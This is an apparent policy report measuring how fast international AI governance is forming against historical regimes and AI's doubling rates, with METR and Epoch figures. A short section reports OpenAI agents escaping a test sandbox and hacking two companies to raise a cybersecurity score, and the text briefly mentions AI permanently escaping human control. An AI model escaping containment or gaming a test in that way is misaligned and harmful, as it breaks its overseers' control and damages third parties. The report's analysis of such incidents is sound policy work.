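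A warning channel for AI also requires a judgement that the hotline did not. Leaders used the hotline to talk during crises they already knew about, but only one government may know about an AI incident. That government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to disclose, and disclosing it might also reveal a weakness in one of its best models. This is a mild form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which openness that reassures a rival can also help that rival.

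### Barbados and a divided vote

On November 23, 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI's risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

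The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of the chips that AI needs. The prospect of this help may persuade poorer countries to take part in a regime, much as the promise of nuclear power helped bring states into the IAEA.

If states met Guterres's deadline, the framework would come five years after ChatGPT. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, according to Hickok and colleagues, so he will not be there to press them. He wants the framework to be globally inclusive, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), so it would need the support of the United States, which had just rejected global governance.

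The next day in New York, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dates the vote to November 25. But the committee probably voted on the 24th, because Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), in which a Russian diplomat discusses the result, appeared at 11:49 p.m. that day, New York time.

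The draft contained few restrictions. It would confirm the UN as a forum where governments discuss how civilian AI can serve development, and it addressed support for the panel and the dialogue. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before proper talks there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to attend the next dialogue.

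The vote is therefore better evidence about trust among the Assembly's members than about their support for international limits on AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created the panel and dialogue without a vote, but 15 months later its members couldn't agree on a text about supporting them. Russia, which sponsored the draft, had told the Security Council two months before the vote that each state should decide on its own controls, so the 79 votes don't represent 79 governments in favour of international limits. The 57 don't all oppose such limits either, since many of those governments already enforce the AI Act.

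### Proposals for an AI agency

People proposed an international AI agency well before ChatGPT. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith suggested one in 2018. In his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*, Simon Chesterman, the legal scholar who thinks major institutions require crises, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA.

The idea spread in 2023. On May 22, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Guterres said on June 12 that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. That October he appointed a UN advisory body, whose final report in September 2024 did not recommend an agency for the time being but left open whether states might later need one with powers to verify and enforce. Hickok and colleagues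 credit that report with helping to bring about the panel and the dialogue.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to host in Shanghai. The plan emphasized cooperation and sharing the benefits of AI, so it resembled the IAEA's promotional work more than its inspections. OpenAI's proposal came six months after ChatGPT's release and Guterres's came just over six months after it, while Baruch's speech came ten months after Hiroshima. As with Baruch's plan, the speed of these proposals doesn't indicate when states might agree to them.

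### The same steps for older technologies

The next table compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation and chemical weapons, using the same kinds of step. Each figure is a founding lag in years. Each treaty is the first global or interregional one after the starting event, whether or not it later worked.

| Step | Nuclear energy, from Hiroshima (August 6, 1945) | Aviation, from Blériot's crossing (July 25, 1909) | Chemical weapons, from Ypres (April 22, 1915) | AI, from ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) |
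|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multilateral body | 0.5 (UN Atomic Energy Commission, January 24, 1946) | 13.0 (ICAN, July 11, 1922) | 64.9 (Geneva working group, March 1980) | −2.5 (Global Partnership on AI, June 15, 2020) or 2.7 (UN panel and dialogue, August 26, 2025) |
| Rival powers' direct channel | 17.9 (hotline, June 20, 1963) | No close counterpart | No close counterpart | 3.8 (announced September 26, 2026) |
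| Binding treaty agreed | 11.2 (IAEA Statute, October 23, 1956) | 10.2 (Paris Convention, October 13, 1919) | 10.2 (Geneva Protocol, June 17, 1925) | 1.8 (Council of Europe convention, September 5, 2024) |
| That treaty in force | 12.0 (July 29, 1957) | 13.0 (July 11, 1922) | 12.8 (February 8, 1928) | None after 4.0 |
| Inspectorate | About 17 (first IAEA inspection, 1962) | 89.4 (ICAO's compulsory audits, January 1999) | 82.0 (OPCW, April 29, 1997) | None after 4.0 |

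Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to support research and share advice. China was not among them, so the UN bodies are the better comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission. In aviation, ICAO's auditors are a looser sort of inspectorate because they check how well governments oversee air safety and do not inspect every airline.

By this count, states reached a treaty text and set up a channel between rivals years sooner for AI than for the earlier technologies, but they took longer to create a UN body than they did for nuclear energy. AI's two empty cells do not yet show that states are being slow. Four years after Hiroshima, states had only a deadlocked commission, and four years after Blériot's crossing they had a failed conference. Four years after Ypres, the treaty that forbade Germany to make gas was still two months away.

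The result changes if we count from 2012, when a program became good at labelling photographs. AI would then be 14.2 years old, and by that age nuclear energy, aviation and chemical weapons all had a treaty in force. States would also have taken 11.9 years to agree on the Council of Europe's convention, slightly longer than in any of the other three cases. Counting from the transformer paper, AI is 9.5 years old, and states still agreed on a treaty text sooner than in the other cases. AI therefore looks slow only if governments should have started on it in 2012.

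The AI entries are also weaker commitments than some of the others. The Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 had to draw up a plan for controlling the bomb, while the UN panel on AI can only report. Both superpowers backed the IAEA Statute, whereas China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and the United States has signed but not ratified it. But early treaties often lacked major powers. The United States stayed out of the Paris Convention and joined the Geneva Protocol decades late, yet both treaties shaped later rules.

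Of the institutions that AI still lacks, an international inspectorate will be the hardest to set up. In the nuclear case, the quickest of the three, inspections began more than five years after states had approved the agency's statute. The Council of Europe's convention creates no international inspectors, so even after it enters into force, states would have to negotiate another agreement to create them.

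## The gap measured against the technology's own rate of change

States have been fairly quick to act on AI when the gap is measured in years. The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents 3.8 years after ChatGPT, while the Moscow–Washington hotline came 17.9 years after Hiroshima. But AI may have changed more in those 3.8 years than nuclear weapons did in 17.9, and negotiating is harder when the technology keeps advancing during the talks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists AI's fast and uncertain development among the differences that critics cite against the comparison.

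The relative lag, which is the founding lag divided by the doubling time, puts a number on this objection.

Suppose that two kinds of rocket each get a treaty after ten years. The range of the first doubles every five years, and the range of the second doubles every year. When the treaties arrive, the first rocket flies four times as far as it did at first, and the second flies 1,024 times as far. The founding lag is ten years for both, but the relative lag is two doublings for the first and ten for the second.

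Real doubling times change from year to year. If we use the average over the whole lag, the relative lag is just the number of doublings between the start and the end:

relative lag = log₂(value at the end ÷ value at the start)

The result depends only on the first and last values. This is convenient for old technologies because it requires only two good figures, but it makes the result very sensitive to the starting value.

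### Warheads and explosive power

According to declassified US government figures, the United States had 2 nuclear warheads at the end of 1945, 5,543 in 1957 and 29,561 in 1968. The stockpile grew about 2,772-fold by 1957, which is 11.4 doublings, or one every 12.6 months on average. The IAEA's founding lag of 12.0 years is therefore a relative lag of 11.4 doublings.

By 1968, when states began signing the NPT, the American arsenal had doubled 13.9 times. The NPT took nearly twice as many years as the IAEA but only about a fifth more doublings, because the arsenal's growth slowed before it peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

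Measuring by the largest explosion to date gives a similar result. The Trinity test released about as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT (21 kilotons). An American test in March 1954 reached 15,000 kilotons, and a Soviet test in October 1961 reached 50,000, which is still the record. The record had therefore doubled 9.5 times by 1957 and 11.2 times by 1968.

The combined explosive power of all American warheads gives a much higher figure. It rose from about 40 kilotons in 1945 to about 17.5 million kilotons in 1957, which is 18.7 doublings. It peaked in 1960 and had fallen back by 1968, even though the number of warheads kept rising for most of that time.

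It isn't obvious that any of these is the right quantity, since neither the IAEA nor the NPT limited the nuclear powers' arsenals. The NPT was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the number of countries that had tested a bomb rose from one in 1945 to three in 1957 and five in 1968. By that count, the treaty's relative lag is only 2.3.

### Aircraft

The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at an airspeed of about 48 kilometres per hour. When states signed the Paris Convention in October 1919, the official speed record was still the 204 kilometres per hour that Maurice Prévost had reached in 1913, because the record-keepers approved no new records during the war. By the Chicago Convention of 1944, the official record was 755 kilometres per hour. Counted in doublings of speed, the relative lag is 2.1 for Paris and 4.0 for Chicago. The Paris figure is a little low because wartime fighters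 had beaten the 1913 record. With the next official record, 275 kilometres per hour in February 1920, it would be 2.5.

The starting value matters far more. The Wrights took off into a strong headwind, and on the first flight Orville covered 37 metres of ground in 12 seconds, about 11 kilometres per hour. Official records measure speed over the ground. With that speed as the starting value, the relative lag of the Paris Convention is 4.2 instead of 2.1, entirely because of the headwind.

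Passenger traffic is probably a better measure than speed, since both aviation treaties were mainly about traffic across borders. But its relative lag can't be calculated from 1903, because there were no airline passengers that year and zero can't double. From a later start, American airlines went from roughly 6,000 passengers in 1926 to roughly 4 million in 1944, which is about nine doublings in 18 years. The official speed record rose from 448 to 755 kilometres per hour over the same period, which is less than one doubling.

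| Founding lag | Years | Quantity | Change | Relative lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima to IAEA Statute in force (1957) | 12.0 | US warheads | 2 to 5,543 | 11.4 |
| | | Largest test, in kilotons | 21 to 15,000 | 9.5 |
| | | Countries that had tested a bomb | 1 to 3 | 1.6 |
| Hiroshima to first NPT signatures (1968) | 22.9 | US warheads | 2 to 29,561 | 13.9 |
| | | Largest test, in kilotons | 21 to 50,000 | 11.2 |
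| | | Countries that had tested a bomb | 1 to 5 | 2.3 |
| Wright brothers to Paris Convention (1919) | 15.8 | Speed, in km/h | 48 to 204 | 2.1 |
| Wright brothers to Chicago Convention (1944) | 41.0 | Speed, in km/h | 48 to 755 | 4.0 |

### Poison gas

Progress in chemical weapons can be traced only through the sequence of new agents, because there is no smooth measure of it. After the chlorine attack at Ypres, German troops used phosgene in December 1915 and mustard gas in July 1917. German chemists found the first nerve agents in the late 1930s, British chemists found a deadlier group in the early 1950s, and the Soviet Novichoks came later.

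About the only way to measure how fast chemical weapons changed is to count the new agents. Between Ypres and the Geneva Protocol, armies adopted the gas that killed the most people in the First World War (phosgene) and the one that injured the most (mustard). All the nerve agents came between the protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ranking agents by how little of each it takes to kill would miss much of what mattered to armies. Mustard gas killed only a small share of the soldiers it injured, but it caused more casualties than any other gas in the war because it burned the skin, which a mask did not prevent. Tonnage tracks the war rather than the technology, since it rose until the armistice and then dropped to almost nothing.

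### How METR measures AI

The most widely cited growth rate for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrived at the figures it published up to May 2026. It wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software, and paid engineers to attempt them against the clock, typically with about four attempts per task. The length of a task is an average of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then tried each task several times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

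log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

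The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These figures are not quite consistent. Growth from one hour to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to about 47 hours.

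They don't have to fit, because METR changed the tasks in between. Its older set had become unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. An earlier change of tasks moved its estimates a lot. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 that January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models were the same. METR also fits its doubling time to many models, while the calculation above uses only two points, and the first is uncertain. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, at 60 minutes, with a likely range of 32 to 106. Starting from 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting from 106 gives 5.1, so 3.6 is plausible but towards the fast end.

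The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a consistent error in the timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects old and new models equally cancels out when we compare them, but one that grows with task length would not. The reanalysis could not rule out a possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have used stronger engineers on its harder tasks.

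The estimate for a single model can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, says not to take the 12 hours literally.

### AI's relative lag

Applying 3.6 months to the whole period since ChatGPT would overstate the growth, because earlier doublings took longer. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Using 210 days up to the end of 2023 and METR's 3.6 months for 2026, the doublings add up as follows:

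396/210 + 366/185 + 365/135 + 269/110 = 1.9 + 2.0 + 2.7 + 2.4 = 9.0

So the US–China channel has a relative lag of about 9 doublings. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* dates the White House's announcement to September 25, a day earlier than the date used here, but this doesn't affect the result. The lag is measured only to the announcement. At the current pace, each further month until the channel works adds almost 0.3 doublings.

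Calculating from the horizons instead of the doubling times gives a higher number of doublings. AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, puts the horizon around ChatGPT's launch at about 30 seconds. This is a rough figure from a weak source, and METR never retested models that old on its newer tasks. Going from 30 seconds to 27 hours takes 11.7 doublings, or about 11.2 if we subtract the eight weeks between the announcement and METR's update. The extra two doublings come mostly from GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. That is a jump of 2.8 doublings, which a 210-day average smooths out.

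A second measure is the computing power used to train frontier language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of estimates by a research group, puts the growth at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, computing power doubled 8.8 times between ChatGPT's release and the announcement, close to the result for time horizons.

Other measures from the same page grow more slowly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years.

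Some people think adoption matters more than capability, and the number of users has grown at a different rate. ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months, and more than a billion people now use AI. That is a little over three doublings, though the first figure covers only ChatGPT. The number of doublings is ten if we count from ChatGPT's first million users, which OpenAI announced five days after its release.

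| Quantity | Doubling time | Doublings from ChatGPT to the announced channel |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from doubling times | 210 days, falling to 3.6 months | 9.0 |
| Time horizon, from 30 seconds to 27 hours | not used | about 11 |
| Training compute | 5.2 months | 8.8 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 4.6 months, then 9 months from 2024 | 6.4 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 2.2 |

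To match the IAEA's 11.4 doublings of warheads, states would need an AI treaty in force by about June 2027 if progress is measured by time horizon, November 2027 by training compute, the middle of 2030 by chip sales, or 2042 by chip performance per dollar. The same treaty could therefore look early or many years late, depending on the measure chosen.

### Why 40 doublings is not a forecast

If AI kept doubling every 3.6 months and states took 12 years to found a regime, as they did with the IAEA, the lag would span 40 doublings (144 months ÷ 3.6 months), or growth of about 1.1 trillion times.

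Forty doublings in 12 years makes little sense as a prediction. Starting from ChatGPT's 30 seconds, it would lead to models that complete tasks taking a skilled person about a million years. Nobody could set such a task or time a person doing it, so the measure would have stopped working long before. A constant pace of one doubling every 3.6 months doesn't fit the past either, since most doublings since 2022 took longer. At the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 196 days, there would be 22 doublings in 12 years.

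Cost is also a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a 100-million-dollar training run would cost about 340 trillion dollars after 12 years, more than the world produces in two years. Developers couldn't keep increasing their spending this way, though they could find cheaper methods.

The American nuclear arsenal shows how extrapolating from early growth can mislead. It held about 30,000 warheads in 1968, but if its 1945–57 growth rate had continued for another 11 years, it would have held more than seven million.

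AI's growth could also slow before money runs out. Epoch AI found that developers' training runs had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On that trend, developers would reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute might grow more slowly after that unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

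There is also evidence that growth is speeding up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of that acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. It found no speedup on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but could easily have missed one because it had only about a year of earlier data.

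### What a doubling is worth

The worst weakness of a relative lag is that it treats every doubling as equal. Going from 100 warheads to 200 let the United States destroy many more cities, but going from 15,000 to 30,000 added much less because there weren't enough targets left.

Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in METR's data. They reanalysed the 228 tasks using whatever curve best fitted their difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI's horizon grew from 2 to 30 minutes, or 3.9 doublings, entirely after ChatGPT. More than a third of AI's 9 to 11 doublings may therefore reflect only a modest gain in ability.

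Some measures have no doubling time. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and since September 2024 the leading score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. The index has no natural zero, so doubling is as meaningless for it as for a temperature in Celsius. A reader who trusts this index more than METR's would see steady and rather fast progress, without explosive growth.

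Tests may also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

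A constant gap of 33 times would not change the relative lag, because it would shrink both ends of the calculation by the same factor. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, AI's usefulness for real work doubles more slowly than its test results do. His evidence for this covers only June to October 2026, too short a period to settle the question.

The measure also treats growth during negotiations purely as a harm of delay, which may be wrong for nuclear weapons. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the weapons' spread. If they are right, some of those 13.9 doublings had to happen before the treaty was possible. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

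### Comparisons that hold

The comparison between the AI channel and the nuclear hotline is unreliable because it depends on when we start the nuclear clock. The American arsenal doubled 13.8 times between Hiroshima and the hotline of 1963, while AI's time horizon doubled 9 to 11 times before the AI channel, so the AI channel came somewhat sooner by this measure. But if we start at the first intercontinental missile in 1957, the arsenal doubled only 2.3 times before the hotline, and the order reverses. The comparison with aviation is also unreliable because it depends on how we measure technological progress. AI's relative lag is well above those of both aviation treaties if we compare training compute with aircraft speed, but it is 2.2 if we use chip performance per dollar, about level with the Paris Convention.

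AI's time horizon and training compute have doubled faster than any historical quantity in this section did, on average, over its full lag. The closest is the total explosive power of the American arsenal, which doubled about every 7.7 months from 1945 to 1957. AI's time horizon doubled about every 6.9 months even in its slower early years. But chip performance per dollar and the number of users since early 2023 have both doubled more slowly than the warheads did.

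On every nuclear measure used here, a year of delay early on also allowed much more change than a year of delay later. In the 12 years between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA, the number of warheads doubled 11.4 times, the yield of the largest test 9.5 times and the number of nuclear-armed countries 1.6 times. In the next 11 years, which ended with the NPT, they doubled 2.4, 1.7 and 0.7 times. Epoch AI expects the trends behind training compute to continue through 2030, so by that measure AI would still be changing rapidly when the experts on autonomous weapons report in 2028.

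## Whether AI will outrun any international regime

Some people conclude from gaps like these that states can't catch up with AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. Effective international regimes take decades to build.
2. The changes in AI that most need governing will come within years.
3. A regime founded after those changes comes too late.

If all three premises are true, states will not found an effective regime in time, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject or weaken at least one premise.

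### A century of technology in ten years

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case for the second premise in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They start from how fast AI's total research effort grows. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many "AI researchers" each year (10 × 2.5). Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI's faster growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of research, but once it does as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's part.

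In their model, which allows for diminishing returns, research effort must grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of technological progress in that time. They raise this to 10,000-fold because slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would hold AI back. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years (5¹⁰). They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers.

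To show what a century of technical progress in a decade would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Physicists split the atom in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But people wouldn't think or negotiate ten times faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a century of normal length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology had advanced ten times faster, the 12 years between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA would have brought 120 years of technical change.

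This strengthens the pessimistic argument, which no longer depends on regimes taking decades to form. Even if negotiators finished in five years, they would have to cope with 50 years of change.

The weak point in the argument that AI will outrun any international regime is its starting date. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. If it takes two, states will have about the median time from breakthrough to treaty in this report, when technologies still without a treaty are included.

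### Do effective regimes take decades?

There is some historical support for the first premise. The nuclear regime took about three decades to become strong and nearly universal, and a chemical weapons ban with inspections took effect 82 years after the gas attack at Ypres. First steps were often much quicker. The UN created an atomic energy commission 171 days after Hiroshima and a committee on outer space 1.2 years after Sputnik. But neither body controlled anything, so these examples don't count against the premise, which is about effective regimes.

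A better objection is that nobody was negotiating for much of the delay. For 8.3 of the 12 years before the IAEA, no government had proposed it, and 43 of the 68 years between the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention passed before steady talks began. When both superpowers wanted the Outer Space Treaty, it went from first drafts to binding law in under 16 months. The long lags were mostly due to governments taking a long time to want an agreement, so they don't show how fast governments can negotiate one.

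Governments may take just as long to want an international regime for AI. The United States told the Security Council in September 2026 that it opposed global governance of AI. Some steps also take years even when every government is willing. The chemical weapons inspectorate opened 4.3 years after states signed its treaty, and the IAEA first inspected a reactor more than five years after states approved its statute. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent AI would dramatically speed up treaty negotiations.

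The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Willing states can agree on a simple treaty in a year or two, but they probably need five years or more for one with working inspectors.

### Does slow adoption leave time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the second premise for most of AI's effects. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of new methods from the making of products and the spread of those products through society. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks come mainly from use, which spreads over decades because people and organisations must change how they work.

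Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Similarly, a study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

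The economy has so far behaved much as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but accepts that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent and employment is rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. More than a billion people now use AI, but that figure includes anyone who opens a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how far firms have reorganised their work.

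AI's abilities have grown faster than either pair of authors expected. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated that AI might automate many month-long expert tasks between 2028 and 2031. A month is about 170 working hours, which is 2.7 doublings from METR's latest figure of 27 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach that level around September 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

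Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, but at Anthropic it seems to have grown quickly. In September 2026 the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough, since it uses ratings from the company's own models, and people still supervised the work.

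Researchers have come close to testing one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence look misplaced, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction, because they had already objected that people often give to charity willingly.

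The larger problem is that some harms don't depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their follow-up that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. It added that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them, which supports the remedy Kapoor and Narayanan prefer. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

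Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, schools and hospitals, but much less time to deal with attacks, weapons and agents that escape during testing. People most often want an international regime for these last three problems.

### Can a late regime still work?

Regimes founded long after a breakthrough have still achieved a good deal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. The NPT helped limit the number, though American promises to defend allies probably did too. The Chemical Weapons Convention led its members to destroy their declared stocks. States adopted the Montreal Protocol 59 years after chemists invented CFCs, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

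In these cases, the harm came in stages or could be undone. Each new nuclear power added to the danger, so it was still worth stopping a tenth country after failing to stop the fifth. But the NPT recognised the special position of the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967, and none of them has given up its weapons. A regime founded late may have to accept the existing distribution of power.

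Many of AI's harms, such as fraud and hacking, also occur as many separate incidents, so a late regime could still reduce them. Other harms can't be reversed. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a small group using AI to seize lasting control of a country, or AI systems permanently escaping human control. For events like these, the third premise is true almost by definition, and only a pre-emptive rule would help.

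To conclude that AI will outrun any international regime, pessimists need to show that irreversible changes will come within years, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI is improving quickly. METR's measurements are evidence of rapid improvement, but they can't show when, or whether, anybody will lose control of AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for acting early because some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it develops superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to offer such a deal.

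The Baruch Plan fits this reasoning, since it came after one side already had the bomb. But bargains made earlier can be hard to keep. States readily signed the gas declaration of 1899 because nobody had the weapon, and broke it once they did. A promise to share superintelligence would be hardest to keep when the winner had most to gain by breaking it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very challenging.

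### Did the break-ins of 2026 act as a shock?

If most of the lag comes before governments want an agreement, a shock could shorten it. The studies of early nuclear history that Hatz reviews suggest that a transformative technology can briefly make governments more open to ambitious plans. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, though most of the proposals failed.

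On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace AI's development to give society time to adapt. A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after the disclosure and asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

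The Security Council held its meeting on frontier AI 64 days after the disclosure, and the United States and China announced their incident channel three days later. The order of events suggests that the break-ins mattered, but some of this had begun earlier. American and Chinese officials had first met on AI in May 2024. On June 8, six weeks before the disclosure, a plan for OpenAI titled *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) had already called for coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed (reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

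By December 5, 137 days after the disclosure, the break-ins had not led to any binding international rule. It is too early to judge, since even the hotline agreement came nearly eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. So far the break-ins seem to have strongly shocked the people who build AI but only mildly shocked governments.

A worse incident might move governments further, but waiting for one would be bad, especially if the harm were irreversible. Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, signed the July statement although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

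### Faster rules and smaller groups

States can also save time by writing rules they can update without a new treaty. ICAO changed its rules on tracking airliners 1.7 years after flight MH370 disappeared, and the chemical weapons convention's members took as long to list Novichok agents. At AI's current pace, though, the time horizon would double nearly six times in 1.7 years. A technical annex on AI would need a much faster procedure, or rules that don't have to change often.

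The legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests rules of the second kind in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book that Chesterman reviews. Maas is sceptical of banning particular AI techniques, because most also have harmless uses, and wants states to focus on what AI systems can do. Outright bans on uses have worked better in the past than bans on techniques, and a ban on using AI in the command of nuclear weapons seems to be gaining support. Such a ban wouldn't become outdated when programmers found a new way to build a model.

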